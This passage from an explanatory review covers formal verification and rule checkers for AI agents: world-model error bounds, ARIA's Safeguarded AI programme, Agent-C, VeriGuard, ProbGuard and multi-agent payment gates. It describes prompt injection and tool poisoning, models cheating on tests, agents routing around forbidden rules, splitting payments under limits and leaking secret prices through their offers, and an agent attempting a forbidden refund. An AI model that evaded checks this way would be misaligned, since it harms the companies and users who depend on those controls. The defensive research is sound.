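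One system can mix levels, with a strict model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. Since no interpretable model is likely to predict people accurately, the paper suggests listing everything a person might do and proving that the requirement holds in every case. For the payment agent, this means the manager in the model might approve any invoice, including a forged one. The company can still prove that no payment goes out without approval, but it can no longer rule out fraudulent payments.

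### When the world model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a simple case of model error. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that the agent meets its specification for n steps. In the real world, the agent then meets the specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

| Chance of model error per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
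|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 in a million | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

These are lower limits, and the agent may do far better because many errors in a model are harmless. But a guarantee of under 0.01% is useless to anyone deciding whether to deploy the agent.

Someone also has to find ε, and past accuracy can be a poor guide. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes a delivery robot that has learned its world model mainly in a warehouse's central corridor. The robot then finds a rarely used shortcut that seems to offer a high reward. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe only because it contains no data on the forklifts that drive there. A planner searches for routes that the model rates highly, so it tends to find routes that the model overrates, and an attacker would look for these deliberately.

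Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. An error in an observation or in the system's memory can lead to an unsafe decision, and the error can persist when the model updates itself on the results.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that the world model include its own uncertainty, so that a less certain model yields a weaker guarantee. They also propose that a self-driving car have a monitor that checks during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, with fewer requirements to meet and weaker assumptions about the road. The monitor helps only with failures it can detect in time.

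### A verified lander and an unverified landing

The essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that such plans will not produce strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term. Its best example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used the verification tool PropCheck to show that the lander's software would not fail because of certain flaws in its own code. Nobody proved that the rover would land safely, or even that the software would keep running if a transistor failed.

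About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, 50 of 100 missions would fail, and perfect software would save about ten of them. That is a worthwhile gain, but the other 40 would still fail for reasons that no proof about the software covers.

The essay also discusses threats that are much harder to model than a landing. It argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a "minimal" cell, which is far simpler than a human one. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. A chatbot that might spread misinformation poses a different problem, because its developers cannot know whose minds to model. Someone may post its answer online or use it in a speech, and even a true statement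 can mislead out of context.

A perfect set of physical laws would not be enough either, because a simulation also needs data about its starting state. Google researchers spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone cannot settle whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on facts about human cells. They propose to infer these facts from data, with cautious allowances for uncertainty. The essay objects that obtaining such data is often the hardest part of modelling and deserves more than a footnote.

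Its last objection is that a buyer with a valid proof about a DNA machine would still have to know that the actual machine matches the one in the proof, down to its wiring. A person using a chatbot over the internet has no direct way to check which program is answering.

### The narrower claims

Critics of the essay replied that it attacks a stronger claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues made. Proving that a DNA machine refuses to make certain listed pathogens does not require simulating a human body. For example, if the machine must reject any order containing 50 or more consecutive letters from the genome of a listed virus, a short program can check this exactly by comparing strings. The paper's other modest examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area.

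The reply is right about these examples but less accurate about the programme as a whole, because Tegmark and Omohundro ask for proofs that designs are safe for humans. The guaranteed safe AI paper also includes, alongside more modest examples, a medical adviser whose world model describes human physiology.

The narrow rules also prevent less than their names suggest. A list of pathogens omits viruses that nobody has designed yet. A customer can split an order between several suppliers and join the pieces later, and researchers have already built an infectious horsepox virus from synthetic fragments. Each machine could obey its rule perfectly, so this is another case where safe components do not make a safe system. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves mention that for 15 years the code guarding against an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was 00000000. A correct proof that the system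 rejected every other code would have added almost no protection.

Omohundro answered the broader objection in the comments under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, arguing that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified, instead of taking today's systems as given. There is good evidence for this approach for software. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that verified components such as the seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The tests used real vehicles, including a helicopter that carries people. The proofs made the helicopter harder to hack but did not cover its flight.

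Verified software can still fail because of its hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the machines they ran on. They propose extending the proofs to processors and sensors, with a protocol that would reveal any tampering. This would cover attacks that proofs about software alone miss, but it would add new assumptions about materials and manufacturing.

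### A sympathetic critic

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and wants it to be one part of safety research. He maintains Hypothesis, a testing tool with about a million users that can also verify some Python programs. But he thinks many papers promise too much. He cites the size of language models and the rounding errors that many proofs ignore, both familiar obstacles in neural-network verification.

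He also argues that a world model only moves the problem, because a developer who has proved an agent safe in the model must still convince everyone that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and why it would or would not be a problem. He says that proving DNA is safe for humans, as proposed, would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

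Dalrymple and colleagues had already argued, in reply to this kind of objection, that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, though a threat model does that too. The proof adds a check that no case *within* the assumptions has been missed, which is valuable for a program with millions of possible traces. The check matters much less if the most likely failure is a false assumption, as it would be with a new virus.

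They also argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't seem to follow. A dangerous planner needs only one working plan and can correct its mistakes as it goes, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the agent might choose. The planner's knowledge might also be stored in weights that nobody can audit.

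Hatfield-Dodds is more favourable to using AI to write verified software, but does not think this can replace work on the safety of general AI. He expects explicit programs to perform worse than machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He also argues that restricting AI to being a tool would not last, because a user could run the tool in a loop, asking it for the best next action and sending each answer to a robot.

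### Facts, timing and the word "guarantee"

Part of the dispute is over what "guarantee" means. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and Dalrymple and colleagues credit better theory with cutting the rate to under 0.4% per decade. Under their definition, a sound bound on the failure rate would count as a guarantee. The essay calls such figures estimates and reserves "guarantee" for a failure rate close to zero. It says claims about rough failure rates would be much more reasonable, so the two sides hardly disagree about bridges. If only a proof counts as a guarantee, Tegmark and Omohundro's statement that proof is the only path to *guaranteed* control is nearly true by definition, but it does not imply that every other method will fail.

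The disagreement about timing has been partly resolved. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon make verification practical, and for software they have been largely right. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The essay had conceded that AI would help with proofs and had placed the difficulty in modelling and specification, where progress is harder to find. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes formal world models as still challenging to construct. The essay also claimed that even human-level AI would not speed up modelling much. That claim looks weaker now that large numbers of agents can work in parallel, although faster thinking does not by itself supply measurements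 of human cells.

The remaining disagreements are about facts rather than definitions. One is whether explicit code can match neural networks at the tasks people want done. The leading AI systems are still neural networks, which so far supports Hatfield-Dodds's position. Another is whether anyone can bound the error of a world model that includes human bodies or human choices, especially when a capable opponent is looking for its mistakes. Nobody has done this, although no theorem rules it out for every useful requirement.

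### What ARIA has built and dropped

The largest practical attempt is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI*, an early call for proposals, describes the original goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. It would provide quantitative safety guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reported that nine teams would work on guarantees for safety-critical uses.

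ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the £18 million machine-learning part, which was meant to train AI to use the programme's tools. Dalrymple wrote in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the past year had exceeded his expectations, so he now expected AI to gain many of the necessary abilities without ARIA's help. He added that ARIA would probably have found no team worth funding.

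ARIA then abandoned a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its applications work to cybersecurity. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way to offer powerful AI than general-purpose chat. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised May 2026 plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, for instance by making software harder to attack.

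These reasons do not include world models proving impossible, so the change does not show that the critics were right. Still, ARIA has moved to the field where requirements are easiest to state and the world model can be mostly other software. The *Safeguarded AI cybersecurity solicitation* (2026) claims a modest benefit, which is that removing whole classes of software attack would let defenders concentrate on the rest.

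Much of what ARIA has funded so far is groundwork. ARIA lists 22 theory projects meant to produce a common formal language for world models, specifications and proof certificates. By September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* marked several as closed and others as active. Work continues on an open-source toolkit that many AI agents could use to build and check proofs together. ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, with aims ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

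Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit. The plan includes tools for this auditing and, as in the self-driving example, monitors that compare incoming observations with the model. It also addresses the essay's point about identity, because a regulator who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question.

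HASH, a start-up that studies the supply of medicines, has done the programme's most concrete work on modelling a physical setting. Its team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built a library of mathematical models of supply-chain processes, and is now working with companies to test applications. ARIA reports no proof that these models match real supply chains within a known error, and no deployed controller with a safety guarantee based on them.

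Working examples elsewhere are much narrower. Engineers write models by hand for settings they know well or can control, such as aircraft control. The verification competition's controllers had at most six state variables. Researchers have also trained agents that learn a world model along with a measure of its error. Delgrange warns that current error estimates often assume a fixed source of data or a fully explored environment. He proposes that agents update these estimates as they work. The verifier would then mark the warehouse shortcut as uncertified until the robot had enough data about the forklifts. His proposal is a research agenda, and nobody has yet built the complete system.

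## Experiments with rule checkers around language-model agents

No verifier can yet handle a whole language model, and nobody has a world model that covers a bank's customers. Since about 2025, researchers have tried the more modest approach of putting a checker between the unverified model and its tools. An agent acts on other systems through tool calls, which are short structured requests such as "refund order 1234 to this card". A program can check such a request against a rule without knowing why the model produced it. The check can be exact whenever a procedure can decide which sequences of actions the rule forbids, as the theorem on exact monitors showed. Most of these checkers do not cover what the agent tells its user, so they do not protect against deception.

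### One tool call, from rule to response

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker called Agent-C. They tested it on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer of an online shop or an airline, and the agent must help while following a written policy. The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity, by email or by name and postcode, before doing anything else. In one test, a customer wants to return a digital camera and gives an order number, and the agent's first move is a call to look up the order without confirming the customer's identity.

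A developer has already translated the rule into logic. Slightly simplified, the part about order look-ups is:

for every time t: if the agent looks up order x at t, then at some earlier time t′ < t it looked up a user by email, and that user owns x

Agent-C adds the proposed call to the trace and uses a constraint solver to check whether any continuation of the longer trace could satisfy the formula. In this case no continuation can, because the trace contains no earlier identification and later events cannot change that. This is Alpern and Schneider's test for a violated safety property, applied before the violation happens.

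Agent-C then discards the call and has the model generate another. If it has access to the model's token probabilities, it can go back to where the tool's name began and retry from there. Otherwise it resends the whole prompt. After repeated failures, it adds an error message to the model's context. In this test, Agent-C steered the agent to identify the customer first. A rival guard uses a second language model to check whether each call follows the policy. It allowed the look-up, and the agent disclosed the order details to a customer it had not identified.

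Kamath and colleagues proved that if a trace complies with the formulas and Agent-C lets a call through, the trace still complies afterwards. If the solver cannot reach an answer, Agent-C blocks the call, so a difficult formula makes the agent less useful but not less safe. The guarantee is weaker for rules about future actions. Under the rule "close every file you open", Agent-C allows the agent to open a file because the agent could still close it. If the model then stops with the file open, Agent-C can only report an error.

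The proof also assumes that no other process changes the data the tools use. This is a serious limitation when several agents share a database. Two payment agents could both pass the check that an invoice is unpaid, and then both pay it.

### Checking a workflow before it runs

Some agents follow a flowchart that a developer wrote in code, with steps for model calls, tools and human approvals. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that extracts this flowchart as a graph from programs written in four common agent frameworks and checks it before the agent runs. To test whether a person must always approve before a sensitive tool runs, it removes the approval steps and searches for a path from the start to the tool, which would be a counterexample. For rules about order, it searches the graph together with a small automaton that tracks progress through the rule.

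The structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph with 5,000 steps, but the 18 realistic test workflows had only 5 to 12 steps each. Five (27%) had structural defects, such as a step with no way out, and ten (55%) had no human approval step. Xavier and colleagues wrote these workflows themselves and included defects on purpose, so the percentages do not measure how common such defects are in practice. A better argument for the method is that it found a missing human review in a workflow where none of ten random runs had taken the faulty path.

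The result is reliable only if the extracted graph is accurate. For the LangGraph framework, the tool identifies a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would probably accept a step called "human_review" that approves everything automatically. An agent that chooses its next step as it goes has no fixed graph to check.

*Lean4Agent* (2026) also covers what each step does. It specifies conditions that must hold before and after every step, and checks that earlier steps provide the conditions later ones need. But it assumes that a language-model step can meet its end conditions if its starting conditions hold, which is the hardest part to establish.

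### A proved rule with unproved inputs

*VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) applies formal verification to the checker itself. A language model turns a request such as "never email anyone outside the company" into a short Python function that allows or refuses an action, and a contract specifying what the function must guarantee. The system asks the user about ambiguities and tests the function. A program verifier then tries to prove that the function meets its contract, and the language model revises the code if the proof fails. When the agent runs, the function checks each action before it happens.

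The proof covers every input the function could receive, but a language model supplies those inputs by reading the agent's messages and extracting details such as the list of recipients. If the model misses a recipient, the proved function will approve an email it should refuse. A language model also writes the contract, and Miculicich and colleagues say the user has to check it by hand.

Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard against attacks that plant malicious instructions in places such as an agent's input or memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 52% of the attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with VeriGuard. The formal proof does not explain this result, because when they added VeriGuard's stages one by one, attack success reached zero before they added the proof. A language-model judge with the same information and no proved code also stopped every attack, but the agent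 completed 40% of its tasks under the judge, compared with 63% under VeriGuard.

They also compared ways of responding to a violation, again with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Response | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
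| Explain it and also block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

When the agent received only an explanation, it sometimes went ahead with the action anyway. Also blocking the action kept the attack rate at zero, and the explanation gave the agent enough information to find another way to finish its task.

### Rules enforced one action at a time

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules with a trigger, a condition and a response. In the paper's example, a bank transfer triggers a rule that asks the user for confirmation if the recipient is not a family member. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or tell the model to reconsider. Checking a rule takes milliseconds. Hand-written rules prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions, all hazardous actions in simulated household tasks, and all traffic violations in a set of driving scenarios.

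These are test results, and AgentSpec has no theorem like Agent-C's. Kamath and colleagues compared the two systems by writing τ-bench's policies in both rule languages. Agents using open-weight models followed the policies 38% of the time on average without a guard, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with Agent-C. According to Kamath and colleagues, AgentSpec's rules cannot refer to data held by the tools, such as who owns an order.

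Agent-C's theorem already implies perfect compliance with its formulas, so its experiments are more informative about usefulness. With Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 75.2% of tasks while following the policy, up from 71.8%, and GPT-5 completed 70.6%, up from 66.1%. The guard also helped these stronger models follow the policy. When a customer who had paid by credit card insisted on a refund to a PayPal account, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a guard tried to make the refund, although its instructions forbade it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person.

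### Estimating the risk of later steps

A rule that looks only at the next action may react too late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that leaves the kitchen while the stove is on. Each step seems harmless until the pot boils dry. The paper's monitor describes each state with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. It then counts how often one state leads to another in recorded runs. In the paper's data, the stove went from off to on in 31 of 184 steps, or about 17%. These frequencies form a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current one.

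Suppose that when the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen, the robot leaves with the stove on in 10% of steps, turns the stove off and finishes in 30%, and stays in 60%. The probability p that it eventually leaves with the stove on satisfies

p = 0.1 + 0.6p

so p is 0.25. The next step is safe nine times in ten, but the whole run is safe only three times in four. If the user requires a 90% chance of safety, the monitor intervenes now.

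In simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a monitor that added a warning to the prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent completed 80% as many tasks as it did without the monitor. A strict version that halted the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with the warning. In driving simulations, where the driving software did not use a language model, the monitor warned of violations up to 15.8 seconds ahead at a setting that raised no false alarms.

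ProbGuard's theorem guarantees that, after enough recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within a chosen margin of the true one, with a chosen level of confidence. The number of runs needed can be enormous because it grows with the square of a quantity that measures how small errors build up, which was between 10 million and 100 million for driving. Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun collected 30 runs per driving scenario, which they say is far too few for the formal guarantee. The estimate also describes how the agent behaved without the monitor, and the monitor's warnings change that behaviour.

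*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes updating a similar model while the agent works, so that the estimates follow changes in the agent's behaviour. Koohestani built a proof of concept around a program-repair agent but did not measure any effect on safety. A developer must define the model's states by hand.

The six systems therefore offer quite different guarantees:

| System | What it guarantees | Horizon | Main assumptions |
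|---|---|---|---|
| Agentproof | No path through the workflow breaks a checked rule | Runs of any length | The graph is fixed and the tool extracted it correctly |
| VeriGuard | The checking function meets its contract | One action at a time | A language model fills in the function's inputs correctly |
| AgentSpec | The chosen response follows when the trigger and condition occur | One action at a time | The conditions recognise every dangerous case |
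| Agent-C | Every call that goes through keeps the trace compliant | The history up to and including that call | No other process changes the tools' data |
| ProbGuard | The estimated risk is close to the true risk | The rest of the run | There are enough recorded runs, and the current state contains everything relevant |
| AgentGuard | Nothing proved; it gives a running estimate | The rest of the run | The hand-made states are adequate and past behaviour is a good guide |

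### Errors in translation

All six systems also need somebody to state the rule correctly in a formal language. Small mistakes are easy to miss, even for specialists. One of the sample policies in *Agentproof*, labelled "Deploy approval", is

deploy → F approve

In the tool's language, this formula requires an approval between one deployment and the next. An agent that deploys first and gets approval afterwards therefore satisfies it, although a company with an approval rule presumably wants approval before deployment.

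Agent-C's refund policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, but the formula for this rule accepts, besides the original method, any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". An invented identifier containing that text would therefore pass the check, although the shop's own software might still reject it.

Language models can write the formulas, but they make mistakes of this kind too. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark called Planetarium, in which a model translates a description of a planning problem into PDDL, a standard language for such problems. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, produced valid PDDL 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% of its translations described the right problem. The best fine-tuned model reached 34.2%. A planner or verifier would accept most of the wrong translations because they are valid PDDL.

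Dantas and colleagues took these figures from a 2025 survey, so the figures are weak evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026. They also concern whole planning problems, which are longer than most safety rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun tested rule-writing more directly by having OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write AgentSpec rules for household tasks. About 96% of the actions its rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazardous actions. Its driving rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios.

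In a newer result covered by the review, GPT-5 translated plans into models that a model checker can read. It scored 96.3% on a combined measure of precision and recall when classifying whether plans met their requirements, but nobody checked whether the translations preserved the plans' meaning. Dantas and colleagues found no study with a semantic error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

Translation errors are easier to find if people test the formula on examples. Testing the deployment rule on the trace "deploy, then approve" would expose its fault. VeriGuard looks for such errors by asking the user questions and running automatic tests, but these only help with cases that somebody thinks to try.

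### The "verifier tax"

A correct rule can still leave the agent unable to finish its task. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents completed τ-bench tasks without breaking a rule. It tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline and 115 retail tasks, with three runs of each. It compared a plain agent with two designs that added a planning step and a verifier. In one, the verifier checked for general errors, and in the other its instructions also contained the domain's rules. A rejected action went back to the agent for up to three attempts, after which the last attempt went ahead anyway, but this happened in only 28 of the 1,980 runs with a verifier.

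The best-known result is that the verifier intercepted 94.1% of forbidden actions that GPT-OSS-20B proposed in the retail tasks. Yet in most settings, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation:

| Model and domain | Completed, no verifier | Completed within the rules, no verifier | Completed, verifier with rules | Completed within the rules, verifier with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
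| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Agents often reached the goal by other routes that the rules also forbid. Dantas and colleagues suggest that blocking drives agents to look for these routes. The table gives little support for this, because nearly all the plain agents' successes also broke a rule, even though no verifier was blocking them. Safe completion did not fall in any row when Sah and colleagues added the verifier. The clearest drawback was extra computation, as agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Runs with a rejection but no tool error succeeded 18.7% of the time, compared with 21.3% for runs with neither, so rejections alone also did limited harm.

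The 94.1% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Sah and colleagues report only three safety rejections for GPT-OSS-20B in retail, yet in about 140 of the retail runs with a verifier, the model succeeded at the task while breaking a rule. The two counts are probably based on different definitions of a violation. The finding that this model never recovered from a safety rejection in retail is also based on only those three cases.

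The study's verifier was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions, so it had the same weaknesses. This means the study does not test formal checking either. Sah and colleagues recommend using ordinary code to check whether the details in a tool call came from earlier steps in the session.

Other experiments with checks written as code had better results. Agent-C was tested on the same benchmark, and its results also count tasks completed within the policy. With Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model not much larger than GPT-OSS-20B, Agent-C raised this share from 25.5% to 53.3% on retail tasks. But Kamath and colleagues used a different audit, and nobody has run both checkers with the same models and the same definition of a violation.

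*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested four simple gates on the airline tasks of a newer version of τ-bench. Each gate is ordinary code that inspects a proposed change and the current data, then allows or blocks the change. Task success for GPT-4o-mini rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a second set of runs showed nearly the same gain. The improvement came from the 26 of 50 tasks in which a gate blocked something. For GPT-5.2, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this result is based on five runs per task and has not been replicated.

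The gates helped because the airline's tools carried out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbade. In 78% of the smaller model's failures, the agent left the data in a wrong state and no tool reported an error. In a retail test where the tools enforced the rules themselves, the gates added little. The benefit of a checker therefore depends partly on how much checking the surrounding software already does.

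### How certain the findings are

Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence in their 38 studies with GRADE, a system from medicine for rating how likely a reported figure is to be close to the true one. None of the nine principal claims received the top rating, "high", and seven received the lowest, "very low". These seven include perfect compliance under run-time enforcement, ProbGuard's early warnings, the speed of workflow checks, the Planetarium figures and the verifier tax. Most rest on one or two studies in narrow, simulated settings.

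Two claims reached a rating of "moderate". One is that models produce grammatically valid temporal logic more than 90% of the time. The other is that none of 16 agents scored above 60% on a safety benchmark with 2,000 test cases. That benchmark dates from 2024, so those agents are now far out of date.

The ratings may be generous. GRADE normally starts observational studies at "low", but Dantas and colleagues started them at "high" because benchmarks are more controlled. One person selected the review's studies in ten days and did not keep the individual screening records. When the team repeated the search in September 2026, it returned only 13 of the 38 studies, along with ten earlier ones that all three screeners thought belonged in the review.

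Some of its summaries are also wrong. It lists "enforcement reduces" safe completion as the verifier-tax claim, but the results of Sah and colleagues contradict this. It gives ProbGuard's task completion rate as 80.4%, but that figure is a share of what the agent completed without the monitor.

A larger gap in the evidence is that none of the seven checking systems compared in the review has been fully evaluated on several agents working together. Only Agentproof covers that case, and only in part.

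## Deployed systems of many agents and the assurance they get

Companies already use teams of agents, but researchers have barely tested formal checkers on them. For example, a company might use three agents to buy its office furniture. The first reads catalogues and reviews and chooses a supplier. The second negotiates a price with a salesperson or with the supplier's own agent, and the third pays. All three are built on language models and share a file of notes.

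A proof about the whole purchase would need a world model that stays accurate for as long as the team is in use. Ordinary features of such deployments make this difficult:

| Feature | Assumption it breaks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Plans made during the run | The possible steps are known in advance | The first agent decides to consult a credit-checking agent |
| Shared memory | Each agent's information is current and comes from a known source | The note "bank details checked" stays in the file after the details change |
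| Changing tools and permissions | An action always has the same effect | An update changes the unit in which the payment tool takes amounts |
| Models updated by their supplier | The policy in the proof is the one that is running | The negotiating agent runs on a new model from Monday |
| Outside agents | The world model covers everyone's behaviour | The supplier's agent invents a rival bidder |
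| People | An approval means that somebody checked | A manager approves 40 orders in a minute |
| Attackers who supply text | Instructions come only from the company | A catalogue contains a hidden order to choose its publisher |

### How often the assumptions fail

Multi-agent systems normally make plans while they run. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) describes a typical arrangement, in which a manager agent works out each subtask from the results of earlier ones, passes it to a group of agents, combines their answers and decides whether to continue. Nobody knows beforehand how many subtasks there will be, so there is no fixed workflow to check.

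Permissions that were safe for one plan may be unsafe for another. *SoK*, a survey of attacks and defences by Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), gives the example of an agent with permission to read email, which it can use to summarise meeting notes or to collect password-reset links, depending on what the messages contain. The survey also argues from the halting problem that nobody can quantify such risks in advance. A company can still measure how often its own agent fails.

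Memory causes errors even without an attacker. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a study by Amazon researchers, found that agents made more errors as their context grew, because they drifted from their role and acted on outdated constraints. In a team, one agent's outdated note becomes another agent's input. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) examined recorded runs of several multi-agent systems and attributed about a third of the failures to poor coordination, such as one agent ignoring what another had said. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best.

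Tools can change while the agents are running. Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, an agent receives descriptions of the available tools and uses them to decide which to call. Whoever maintains a tool can therefore alter the agent's behaviour by editing the tool's description, without changing its code. Attackers use the same method, known as tool poisoning.

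Developers update their models often. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the security start-up Gray Swan, lists five new models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind between 10 and 18 November 2026. Two of them, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, came from Google DeepMind within a week of each other. On one test, Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs and Neon in 8.0%, so results for one model are a poor guide to closely related models.

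Outside agents may be hostile. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, attackers who controlled some of the agents in a group succeeded up to 100% of the time against existing methods of combining the group's answers. Wang and colleagues propose choosing the answer that is closest in meaning to enough of the others, and prove a limit on how far attackers can then shift the result. The method relies on most of the group being honest, and there is no such majority when the company's agent negotiates with a supplier's agent. It would also be risky for payments, since two answers that differ by one digit of an account number would probably be scored as almost identical in meaning.

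The evidence on hostile text is the most extensive. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's reported results for its model GPT-6 Sol, which scored 99.99% for robustness against direct attempts to override its instructions but 97.13% when the attack was hidden in outside content. If the second figure means that each attempt has an independent 2.87% chance of working, 24 attempts give an attacker an even chance of at least one success. Whole products may do worse. In a review of 100 agents in commercial use, covered in Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), only 11% withstood a single hostile document. The 97.13% and 11% figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI scored a model on its own tests while the review assessed complete agents.

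### What the company can claim

Suppose that every payment goes through a gate, a short program with the only credentials for the company's bank account. When a manager approves an order, an approval service issues a token, which is a digitally signed record of the payee's account, the maximum amount and a serial number. The company wants to prove this rule:

no payment above £1,000 without a valid approval token

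The gate pays amounts up to £1,000 without a token. For a larger payment, it checks the token's signature, the account and the amount, and confirms that the serial number is new. As with the four-state agent, the proof is by induction. The rule holds before the first payment, and the gate makes a payment above £1,000 only if all the checks succeed. The proof does not depend on the language models, so it holds even if an attacker controls all three agents.

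The rule is weaker than it looks, though. The payment agent could settle a £2,700 invoice in three parts of £900 without any approval. To prevent this, the gate can keep a running total S of everything it has paid without a token this month, and make another such payment of x only if

S + x ≤ £1,000

It must check and update the total in one indivisible step, or two simultaneous payments could both pass the check. S starts each month at zero and can never exceed £1,000, so that is the most the company can lose in a month without an approval. The total has to cover all payees together, because with a separate total for each supplier, an agent could exceed the limit by spreading the money over several accounts.

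The proof also assumes that there is no other way to pay, such as a browser with a saved company card or a supplier account that lets the company buy on credit. Computing the closure of the whole team's capabilities can reveal such routes if the company has listed the relevant tools and rules.

Only some of the company's requirements can be proved in this way:

| Claim | What the company can do | What the result depends on |
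|---|---|---|
| No payment above £1,000 goes out without a valid token | Prove it | A correct gate, a secret signing key and no other payment route |
| Each token pays only once | Prove it | The gate checks and records the serial number in one step |
| The payee's account never comes from a supplier's message | Prove it | The gate uses a register of accounts that the agents cannot edit |
| The first agent chooses suppliers that an expert would accept | Measure it | Experts review a representative sample |
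| Hidden instructions in a catalogue do not affect the choice | Measure it | The testers' attacks resemble real ones |
| Managers notice false invoices | Measure it | Managers cannot tell which invoices are tests |
| The second agent never misleads the supplier | Have people rate its messages | Nobody can yet state the claim formally |

The company may want the negotiating agent to keep the company's maximum price of £20,000 secret. A filter can block any message that contains this number, but the agent could still reveal it by rejecting £20,100 and accepting £19,900 at once. Complete secrecy has an exact definition, which is that the agent sends the same messages whatever the maximum is. This is too strict to be useful, because an agent that met it could not use the maximum at all. The company could instead give the number to a separate program that only accepts or refuses the final price.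 The supplier would then learn much less, though still something.

"Never misleads the supplier" is harder to state formally because it raises the same problems as a ban on deceiving users. The rule would also have to settle which negotiating bluffs are acceptable in that trade, since human buyers often say "this is our final offer" when they are willing to pay more.

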